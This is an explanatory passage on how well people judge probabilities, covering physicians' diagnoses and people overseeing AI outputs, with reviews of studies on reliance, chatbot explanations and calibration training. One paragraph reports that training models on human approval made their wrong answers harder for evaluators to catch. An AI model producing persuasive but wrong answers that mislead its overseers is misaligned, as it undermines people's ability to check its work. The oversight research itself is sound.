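| Less skilled, limited to 153 diagnoses | 153 | 40 | 93 | 453 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses pneumonia nearly twice as often as her colleague and misses more than three times as many cases, though she is no more cautious by temperament. A hospital that compared her 281 diagnoses with her colleague's 153 might tell her to stop overdiagnosing. If she complied, she would avoid 111 false alarms but miss 17 more cases, and the total harm would rise. A company that gave every reviewer of AI-written code the same quota of flags could cause the same kind of harm.

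The harm here comes from making people of unequal skill diagnose equally often. Both radiologists in the example already share a threshold of 10%, as long as the threshold is a calibrated probability. They differ in how suspicious an X-ray has to look before it reaches 10%. For the less skilled radiologist, even a fairly normal image can leave a 10% chance of disease.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimated that variation in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and that improving skill would work better than uniform guidelines. The remaining 61% isn't a measure of preferences, partly because skill and preference affect decisions together. The radiologists also gave no probabilities, so one who overestimates the chance of pneumonia looks the same in these data as one who considers misses especially harmful, as Ana looked the same as Chloe. The study separates discrimination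 from everything that moves the threshold, including poor calibration.

### Why doctors differ from rain forecasters

Doctors may be unable to check their judgements the way weather forecasters can with a rain gauge, because the definitive test can be expensive, risky or hard to justify for someone who seems well. Dawson gives this as the reason doctors fail to recognise mistaken judgements, and cites outpatient pneumonia as an example.

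Physicians also get less feedback about some errors than others. A physician who X-rays only the patients she suspects have pneumonia will discover many of her false alarms and few of her misses. One who prescribes antibiotics without an X-ray may discover neither. Most coughs clear up without treatment, so when the patient recovers, she can easily conclude that he had pneumonia and the drug cured it.

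Still, a lack of outcomes can't fully explain why physicians would estimate 90% when they should estimate 20%. A physician who ordered X-rays for every patient she gave a 90% chance of pneumonia would see four out of five come back negative. To learn from this, she would need a record of her estimates, which doctors have little reason to keep. An X-ray that rules out pneumonia can feel like a successful precaution rather than a failed prediction.

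Doctors' informal sense of a base rate can also depend on their specialty. Dawson describes a study in which surgeons all estimated the same number, the death rate for their hospital's entire surgical service. Surgeons in high-mortality specialties, such as heart surgery and neurosurgery, gave estimates more than twice as high as surgeons in specialties like plastic surgery.

Considering one disease at a time may also inflate clinicians' probability estimates. Course notes from the University of California, San Francisco describe a survey in which clinicians estimated the probability of several competing diagnoses for a patient. Their estimates for active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%, with a median of 65%. Each clinician's probabilities usually added up to much more than 100%, although the diagnoses were supposed to be mutually exclusive, so some of the estimates were too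 high whatever illness the patient had. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that medical students may learn about test accuracy but lack training in probability as part of their clinical work.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a nuisance, while sending home someone with pneumonia can be fatal. A doctor who treats at a 10% chance of disease should expect up to nine false alarms for each real case at that level of risk. Her patients' records will then appear to show frequent overdiagnosis, even if all her probability estimates are correct.

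### Does a high number express caution?

Doctors who say 90% may mean that pneumonia would be bad enough to justify acting as if the patient had it, rather than that they literally believe the number. Dawson calls this value-induced bias, in which people judge an outcome to be more likely because it is bad, and cites two studies that found it in medical settings. The clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described treating to be safe. One said that they "treat a lot of things empirically to cover in case it is pneumonia".

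A clinician can reasonably treat for pneumonia out of caution, even at a low probability, without believing that it is likely. Raising the probability estimate as well counts the harm of a missed case twice. Suppose a doctor treats anyone with at least a 10% risk because missed cases are so dangerous. If her worry also leads her to estimate a 3% risk as 30%, she treats someone whom her own threshold would have excluded.

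Caution can't explain all the errors, either. The question about the disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 involved no patient to protect, yet the median answer was 95% when the correct answer was 2%. In the pneumonia and strep studies, physicians were assessing real patients, so we can't tell how much of the probability they stated was belief and how much was worry.

The explanation affects what we should expect from recalibration. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 72.5% of respondents would prescribe antibiotics even after a negative chest X-ray. A quarter put the remaining chance of pneumonia at 30% or less, and slightly more than a quarter would withhold treatment. If they all used the same threshold for prescribing, it would be a little above 30%. The real chance was 10–19%, so with that threshold and accurate beliefs, none of them would prescribe. But if these doctors say "30%" just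 to express a modest risk that they think is worth treating, they could learn the correct number and still prescribe.

In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (1995), Poses, Cebul and Wigton tested whether better probability estimates led physicians to make better treatment decisions for sore throats. Teaching had already improved the physicians' estimates of the probability of strep, but their treatment decisions did not improve to match. The physicians had apparently accepted the new numbers without concluding that they should prescribe differently.

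The physicians' thresholds may have fallen along with their estimates, so that a physician who used to treat at a stated 50% might now treat the same patients at 10%. Or they may never have based the decision on the probability, and were responding to something else, such as what the patient wanted. Christensen-Szalanski's work on pneumonia gives some support to the first explanation, because most physicians in it appeared to use a cut-off probability, above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. The cut-offs differed greatly between physicians, so the same correction could change one physician's prescriptions but not another's.

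A later trial, McIsaac (2002), *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts*, tried to influence the decision more directly by reminding family physicians to use a score that estimates the risk of strep from a patient's symptoms. The prompts did not reduce prescribing. Among the 621 patients analysed, physicians who received the prompts diagnosed tonsillitis, strep throat or pharyngitis in 38.6% of their patients, compared with 28.9% in the control group, although the two groups had similar rates of strep on throat culture. Physicians prescribed antibiotics for 54.8% of patients with those diagnoses. The score may have drawn attention to the throat and encouraged diagnoses that lead to a prescription, though the trial wasn't designed to test this.

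Changing decisions by correcting probabilities therefore also requires an agreed decision threshold. Without one, the correction may improve the doctor's Brier score but leave the doctor's decisions unchanged.

### Which fault dominates in which task

Dawson's review covers enough kinds of judgement to show how much the balance between the faults varies. The d-prime values here are converted from the published ROC areas using the bell-curve model.

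| Judgement | ROC area | Approximate d-prime | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strep in adults with sore throats | 0.67 | 0.6 | Estimates far too high |
| Pneumonia in outpatients | 0.73 | 0.9 | Poor |
| Survival of seriously ill patients (SUPPORT) | 0.78 | 1.1 | Mortality overestimated |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | 1.6 | Good, except too high between 30% and 70% |
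| Death in intensive care | 0.83–0.90 | 1.3–1.8 | Varied |

Poor calibration is the most visible fault in physicians' judgments of sore throats and outpatient pneumonia, but discrimination was also weak. Correcting the probabilities would therefore still leave physicians with many hard choices between treating the healthy and missing the sick. Recalibration would help more with SUPPORT's survival estimates, and with intensive care where calibration was off, because discrimination was better. Emergency physicians judging heart attacks had neither fault to a serious degree. Among the Veterans Affairs radiologists, differences in skill mattered a great deal, and calibration remains unknown.

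These ROC areas don't rank the doctors by ability, because they also depend on how much the patients differ. Intensive-care patients range from nearly recovered to close to death, so some are easy to tell apart, whereas people who come to a clinic with a cough may all look much alike. Even with the same clinicians and patients, accuracy depends on which outcome they are asked to predict. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* describes a study of 303 intensive-care patients in which physicians were most accurate about six-month survival and least accurate about later cognition. Nurses were most accurate about survival in hospital and also least accurate about cognition.

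The lens model can sometimes help explain why discrimination is weak. In a study by Speroff and colleagues, summarised by Dawson, physicians judged the state of a patient's circulation without inserting instruments to measure it. Laboratory results, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms supplied 30% of the explained variation in the true state, but accounted for only 7% of the variation in the physicians' judgements. The physicians also gave too much weight to their own impression of whether the patient had heart failure. They already had the useful information but needed to rely on it more, so a new display that repeated it might have achieved little.

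## Why do people miss errors in AI outputs?

An overseer often has her own opinion to compare with the AI's answer. She may miss an error because she can't tell what the right answer is. Or she may have the right answer and give it up because the AI disagrees. These failures need different remedies, but many experiments report only how often people ended up right, so their results don't show which one occurred.

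### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem, treating an error in the AI's output as the signal. They argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both the overseer's sensitivity and her response bias, their term for the criterion.

To help predict whether a condition will affect resolution or calibration, we can ask whether it changes the evidence the overseer has or how much evidence she demands. On that reasoning, some common conditions should work as follows.

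| Condition | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| More time to check each output | Higher sensitivity |
| Knowledge of the subject | Higher sensitivity |
| Access to the AI's sources | Higher sensitivity, if errors show up in them |
| Responsibility for harm from a miss | Flags on less evidence |
| Blame for delays | Flags only on more evidence |
| Being told that the AI is 96% accurate | Flags only on more evidence |

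One condition can affect both sensitivity and response bias. Time pressure, for example, may stop a reviewer from reading the code and also make her reluctant to delay it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The first two affect sensitivity, and the third could easily affect response bias, because an overseer who can't get an output corrected has little reason to flag it.

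Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which requires researchers to first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose an AI shortlists 10% of the men who apply for a job and 5% of the women, and the women have less experience on average. The shortlist is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates, but it may be fair if it means treating equally experienced people alike. If a recruiter consistently applied the second standard and a researcher scored her by the first, she would look insensitive to unfairness. Training her to spot errors or giving her a better display wouldn't help until they agreed on what counts as an error.

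In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment that separates the two quantities. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one also got an explanation and another got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had such tools but no recommendation.

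Accuracy and d-prime did not differ reliably between the groups. But participants who saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those who worked alone, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. Participants who had only the tools did not differ reliably in criterion from those who worked alone.

Accuracy can stay the same when people's criterion shifts. Suppose d-prime is 1, half the sets contain the theme, and the criterion falls from 0.17 to −0.17. Accuracy is 69% before and after, but people now miss 25% of real themes instead of 37%, and accept 37% of false themes instead of 25%.

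Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion, as the table would predict. However, the criterion in this experiment was for accepting a theme and not for overruling the AI, so the result doesn't show that recommendations make people slower to flag AI errors. It also can't separate belief from threshold. The recommendations may have led people to think that themes were more common, or to settle for less certainty. (A criterion can shift in AI overseers too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that longer accounts of an AI's checking left other models' error detection near its maximum, but led some of them to reject many more correct answers.)

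### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition does not separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They examine cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compare her choices with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

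Suppose Emil and Fay each disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, so either the person or the AI is right on each one. Fifty questions are routine, and the AI is right on 40 of them. The other fifty are unusual, and the AI is right on only 15. Someone who always followed the AI would get 55 right, and someone who never did would get 45. The better score, 55, is the baseline. Someone who followed the AI on the routine questions and ignored it on the unusual ones would get 75, which is the benchmark.

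Emil and Fay both follow the AI 70 times. Emil picks those 70 questions at random and gets 52 right on average. Fay follows the AI on all the routine questions and on 20 of the unusual ones, and gets 67. Nobody who follows the AI 70 times could expect to do better than Fay. Guo and colleagues define two losses:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at the person's rate of following) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

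Discrimination loss = (best possible score at that rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

| | Times following the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 70 | 52 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Fay | 70 | 67 | 0.40 | 0 |

The ideal number of times to follow the AI is 50. If a manager told them both to cut back to 50, Fay could stop following it on the 20 unusual questions and get 75 right. Emil would still choose at random and would get 50 right, slightly fewer than before, because the AI is right more often than he is overall.

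The usual definition leads to contradictory advice about Emil. He does worse than the AI alone, which suggests he should follow it more. But about two thirds of his mistakes come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests he should follow it less. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published experiments.

Discrimination loss corresponds closely to poor resolution. Reliance loss, like a count of flags, can't distinguish between the other two faults. The same reliance loss could arise because Fay overestimates how often the AI is right, or because Fay knows its true record but still follows it to avoid an argument.

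Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, and the clearest result came from one by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their answers when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust in the AI would have barely improved their performance.

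In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was had about the same reliance loss as those who saw the words that mattered to the AI highlighted, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't show which ones the AI got wrong. Perhaps people compared the figure with their own confidence about each review and overruled the AI only when their confidence was higher. The experiment wasn't a good test of selective reliance, though, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by overruling it.

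In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. Their estimates were better than their predictions, and no fixed threshold on the estimates reproduced the predictions, so participants lost some of the information in their estimates when they turned them into decisions. Teaching such people to estimate probabilities better might change their decisions less than one would hope, as happened with the physicians who treated sore throats.

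The size of the discrimination losses is less certain than their importance. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues calculated the benchmark from the outcomes of the same cases that people judged. When every case is a unique text, this compares people with someone who already knows the answers, so part of the loss may be uncertainty nobody could have removed. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which tends to set the benchmark too low instead, and reached the same conclusions.

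### Judging a chatbot by its explanation

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, so they have to judge it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination separately in this situation. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

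Steyvers and colleagues also recorded each model's own confidence, which the participants couldn't see. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the discrimination gap.

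| Model and task | Model's accuracy | ROC area of the model's confidence | ROC area of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, the AI models' confidence has a d-prime of about 1.0, and people's estimates have a d-prime of about 0.3. To flag 80% of the wrong answers, people would also have to flag about 70% of the right ones. Someone who could see the AI model's confidence would have to flag about 44% of the right answers.

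The calibration gap is the difference between how well a model's confidence matches its true accuracy and how well people's estimates of that accuracy match it. For all three models, people's estimates were much worse calibrated than the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups judgements with similar probabilities and averages the absolute difference between the stated probability and the actual accuracy. By this measure, people's estimates for GPT-3.5's answers were off by about 29 percentage points. On the exam questions, people were poorly calibrated mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

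The participants therefore had both poor calibration and poor resolution. Recalibration could have removed most of the excess trust, but their ROC area would have stayed near 0.59. Among these mostly non-expert participants, those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did not do reliably better than the rest on either measure.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer. They did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since the ROC area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate evidence that the two did not really differ. Length therefore affected calibration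 and left discrimination alone. (Both areas are lower than in the first experiment, probably because Steyvers and colleagues assigned the sure and unsure wording without regard to whether the model was really sure, which made the wording a useless cue.)

They then simulated wording that matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements in which a model with low confidence happened to say it was not sure, one with medium confidence that it was somewhat sure, and one with high confidence that it was sure. Both gaps were narrower in this subset for all three models. Because the simulation reused existing answers, it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot whose wording they had learned to rely on.

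In terms of the lens model, much of the problem was the low fidelity of the information system. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but the default explanations did not convey it. When the wording conveyed some of that information, people used it without training. The poor discrimination in the first experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about the explanations participants saw, but weak evidence about their ability.

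Matching the wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They mostly chose the model's answer, and when they changed it, they were right only 33% of the time. This matters less for an overseer than for a student, because an overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still flag a doubtful one and pass it to someone who does.

The models in this study are old, and current models answer such questions correctly far more often, so the levels it measured are now of historical interest. The method is still useful as models get better, because a company that measured only calibration might conclude that its overseers had improved when only the model had. Suppose a person gives every answer a 90% chance of being right. She is far too trusting of a model that is right 55% of the time but perfectly calibrated with one that is right 90% of the time, even though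 she has learned nothing and still misses every error.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the way developers train chatbots may make explanations too convincing. In one common method, people choose the answers they prefer and the developer trains the model to produce more like them. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch. That result comes from an earlier generation of models. A rise in misses alone also doesn't show that evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the training may have made right answers more convincing too.

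### Wrong advice about X-rays and heart sounds

Researchers running medical experiments often report only accuracy, but this can still be informative if they report it separately for right and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to risk categories. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

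Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so they overruled 20.3% of correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the right category 19.8% of the time, so they overruled at least 19.8% of wrong suggestions. They may have overruled more, since they could have replaced one wrong category with another. The same reasoning gives approximate d-prime values for all three groups.

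| Readers | Correct suggestions overruled | Wrong suggestions overruled, at least | d-prime, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The three groups overruled correct suggestions about equally often, so the experienced readers were better at picking out the wrong ones, not simply more suspicious of the AI. This interpretation assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were about as hard to read as the others. Warning inexperienced readers not to trust the AI so much might only have led them to overrule more suggestions, both correct and wrong. The experiment is usually described as an example of automation bias, which would suggest giving that warning.

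When an AI deteriorates, trust that was justified last month may be too high today. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied this situation in a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. They read that an AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then used it to help classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they got worse in steps.

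| Block of ten recordings | AI correct | Participants correct with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
| Third | 50% | Above the AI, below unaided participants |
| Fourth | 0% | 58% |

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Their first answers measured unaided accuracy, which did not decline reliably across the four blocks. The recordings therefore weren't getting harder, and the decline in assisted accuracy came from the AI's advice.

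Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers even showed a picture of the sound that didn't match the recording, as an extra sign that something was seriously wrong.

The decline may have been hard to see because each physician judged so few recordings. A physician who is right about 80% of recordings on her own, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, can expect to disagree with the AI on about three recordings in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the fourth. With so few cases, chance could easily produce the increase from three to five. A hospital that compared hundreds of its physicians' first answers with the AI's would see the change much sooner, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving more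 of this monitoring to hospitals and developers.

If the AI were 96% accurate, as the same physician had been told, she would be right to defer to it, because the odds would be six to one in its favour whenever they disagreed. At the 60% accuracy of the second block, the odds are nearly three to one in her favour. She is as skilled at hearing heart murmurs as before, but she now abandons correct diagnoses because her belief about the AI's accuracy is outdated.

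Something like this probably happened in the trial. In the fourth block, the group that judged first was less accurate in its final answers than in its first ones, so some participants switched from the right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. Better hearing or a clearer recording would not have prevented those misses. The group's confidence in its first answers also fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did, although those answers hadn't become reliably worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants responded to the disagreements by doubting themselves.

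The trial can't show whether the participants' beliefs about the AI or their threshold for overruling it was at fault. Their self-rated trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but no rule converts such a rating into a probability that the AI is wrong.

The percentage correct in the last block doesn't measure discrimination either. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so the 58% is just the share that participants overruled, and someone who rejected every recommendation without listening would have scored 100%. For a rough comparison, the 81% accuracy in the first block means that participants overruled between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations there, depending on how often they caught the AI's one error. They overruled the AI much more often in the last block, which suggests some ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, although part of the increase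 may come from their falling trust.

The researchers expected that judging first would make people better at resisting wrong advice. It didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the fourth block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of the time for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap is about 1.7 standard errors. The trial therefore doesn't support judging first as a remedy, and it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. The result makes sense if participants missed errors because they overestimated the AI, since writing down a diagnosis doesn't help a physician learn that the AI has broken down.

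### Rejecting an AI's accusations

People can also trust an AI too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether short accounts of personal experiences, such as a car accident or an operation, were true. Each participant read ten accounts, each shown with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The verdicts ranged from −50 (confident it was a lie) to +50 (confident it was true), and participants answered on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for the others.

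When the AI called an account a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it called an account true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". The pattern was similar even for the accurate AI, at 17 and 3 points. In this task, rejecting a correct accusation is a false alarm about the AI, although it lets a liar through.

Participants moved further from the AI's accusations when the AI was more confident. The scale could produce much of this pattern even if confidence itself did not put them off. Suppose someone ignores the AI and answers +15 every time because she assumes that most people are honest. Her answer is 20 points from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 60 points from a confident one of −45. For verdicts of "true" at +5 and +45, the distances are 10 and 30. The effect of confidence on accusations and on verdicts of "true" also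 depended on how accurate the AI was, but this result disappeared when Loconte and colleagues put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

This study does measure discrimination. The accurate AI alone had a ROC area of 0.90, but the answers of the people it advised had an area of only 0.76. The weak AI had an area of 0.54 and its participants 0.57, which is not a reliable difference. If participants had only moved every verdict from the accurate AI towards "true" by the same rule, the area would have stayed at 0.90. They must also have changed the order of the accounts, moving some verdicts more than others in ways that had too little to do with whether the account was true. Some of that loss may be repairable, because the calculation pools answers from people who may have used the scale differently. If one person is always more trusting than another, correcting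 each person's answers separately would recover part of it.

Loconte and colleagues offer several explanations for the reluctance to accept accusations of lying. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed from its judgments more, so overconfidence probably played a part. People also tend to assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. This usually serves them well because most everyday statements are true, but half the accounts in this experiment were lies, so the habit would have made participants' estimates too trusting. Calling someone a liar also has unwelcome social consequences, which could have made participants demand more evidence before doing so, whatever they believed. Telling them that half the accounts were false might correct the assumption of honesty, but it wouldn't remove the social consequences of an accusation.

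## What can training change?

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports one of the most intensive attempts to train calibration. People assessed 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions. According to *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), each general-knowledge question had two possible answers, and people chose one and stated the probability that it was right. After every session, they received a chart of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Such information about a person's own record is called performance feedback.

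Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with only three sessions. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and with eight people who had studied probability judgement, including themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 questions.

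| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Rise in confidence for each point of accuracy | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had less than half the calibration error of the untrained group, so the benefit of training seems to have lasted. Trained people claimed certainty less often, and they were right 96% of the time when they did, compared with 85% for untrained people.

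The last row compares hard questions with easy ones. If people's confidence rose as much as their accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones, the figure would be 1. For the trained group it was 0.30, no better than for people with no training. They had learned to be less confident, but not to recognise when more confidence was justified. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the group may have been well calibrated on the new test only because it was about as hard as the questions they had trained on. An overseer with this kind of training could become badly calibrated again if her company switched to an AI model that made fewer mistakes.

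The researchers knew that most people are overconfident, and they overcorrected. Knowing about a bias doesn't usually have even that much effect. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on this research programme, says that warning people about overconfidence does not improve their judgements, while intensive training with personal feedback does. (It also says that the researchers were no more sensitive to difficulty than anyone else, which contradicts the 0.60 in the original data.)

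### Two kinds of feedback in one experiment

Those studies gave people feedback only on their own record. Stone and Opel compared this with environmental feedback, which is information about the cues that go with each outcome. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. The students stated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. They judged 100 slides before training and 100 new ones afterwards, half of them easy and half hard.

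Between the two tests, 29 students received performance feedback. A researcher showed each of them a calibration chart, explained it for two to five minutes, and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and then practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task.

| Hard slides, before and after | Performance feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
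|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| Resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change resolution. The lecture raised resolution, with no reliable effect on calibration on these slides. Because the lecture was also training, this experiment is strong evidence against the idea that poor resolution always requires better tools.

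It also shows that calibration can be of little use without knowledge. After performance feedback, the students' Brier score on the hard slides was still worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. They had mostly stopped answering 0% or 100% and stayed between 30% and 70%.

On the easy slides, the lecture raised correct answers from 74% to 81%, but confidence rose faster, so overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, and the students reasonably but wrongly assumed that knowing the rules would let them answer nearly everything. A course on the warning signs of a bad code change could similarly help reviewers catch more bad changes but make them too sure that a change with none of the signs was safe.

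The results on the easy slides are weaker in other respects. Neither group beat the untrained students by a reliable margin on the quality its training was meant to improve, partly because the untrained students improved as well. The calibration and resolution figures may also be inflated. Each student judged 50 slides of each difficulty and could choose from 11 probabilities, which left so few judgements at each level that chance alone can raise both figures by as much as about 0.04. Students who used fewer levels after performance feedback would have had less of this inflation. The drop in overconfidence and the rise in correct answers don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

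Telling people that their resolution is poor doesn't seem to improve it. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback about calibration improved calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Feedback about resolution had little more effect than telling people the outcomes. This makes sense, because a forecaster who learns that her 70% and 30% forecasts come true equally often still doesn't know what she should have looked at.

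### Better calibrated or just less confident?

Most people in these experiments began overconfident, so any training that made them less sure would have improved their calibration. To test whether training teaches people anything more, researchers need a task on which people start underconfident. Kelly and Mandel unintentionally used such a task in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024).

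Researchers tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three- to four-hour commercial course. The course combines repeated feedback with exercises such as imagining that one's answer is wrong and explaining why. In one task, the analysts judged statements about which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

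Before the course, the analysts were overconfident in their ranges, which were far too narrow, but underconfident about the statements. The course made them less confident on both tasks, so their ranges became better calibrated while their underconfidence about the statements got worse. Their average bias across the two tasks fell from 0.21 to 0.01, but this overstates the improvement because the remaining overconfidence in their ranges cancelled out the increased underconfidence about the statements.

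Analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence but didn't make them better at monitoring how much they knew. The study had no untrained group, but a general effect of taking the test twice would not easily explain these results. The course's content may partly explain the shift towards lower confidence, since it covers overconfidence at length and underconfidence much less.

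This matters for overseers because misbehaviour is often rare, so a very low suspicion is often correct. Ana gave the 100 login changes a 10% chance of being bad when the true figure was 40%, but she was right to give the other 900 about 1%. If a trainer told her to be less sure of herself and she halved all her log-odds, her 10% would become 25% and her 1% would become 9%. At the team's threshold of 20%, she would now catch the 40 bad login changes. But if the team later lowered its threshold to 5%, she would flag all 1,000 changes. A chart of her record would have shown her that only the 10% needed correcting.

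Short training can still help overconfident people. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a college football forecasting tournament with 153 business students. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced the students' overconfidence and improved their calibration and accuracy. The study was exploratory, and because it covered only one sport, we can't tell whether the students learned anything beyond being more cautious.

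### Learning from an AI's probabilities

Performance feedback needs a long record of each person's judgements. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, from November 2026, tested a simpler method, letting people watch an AI express its uncertainty. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally they judged images with no feedback and no AI. Their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in this last phase.

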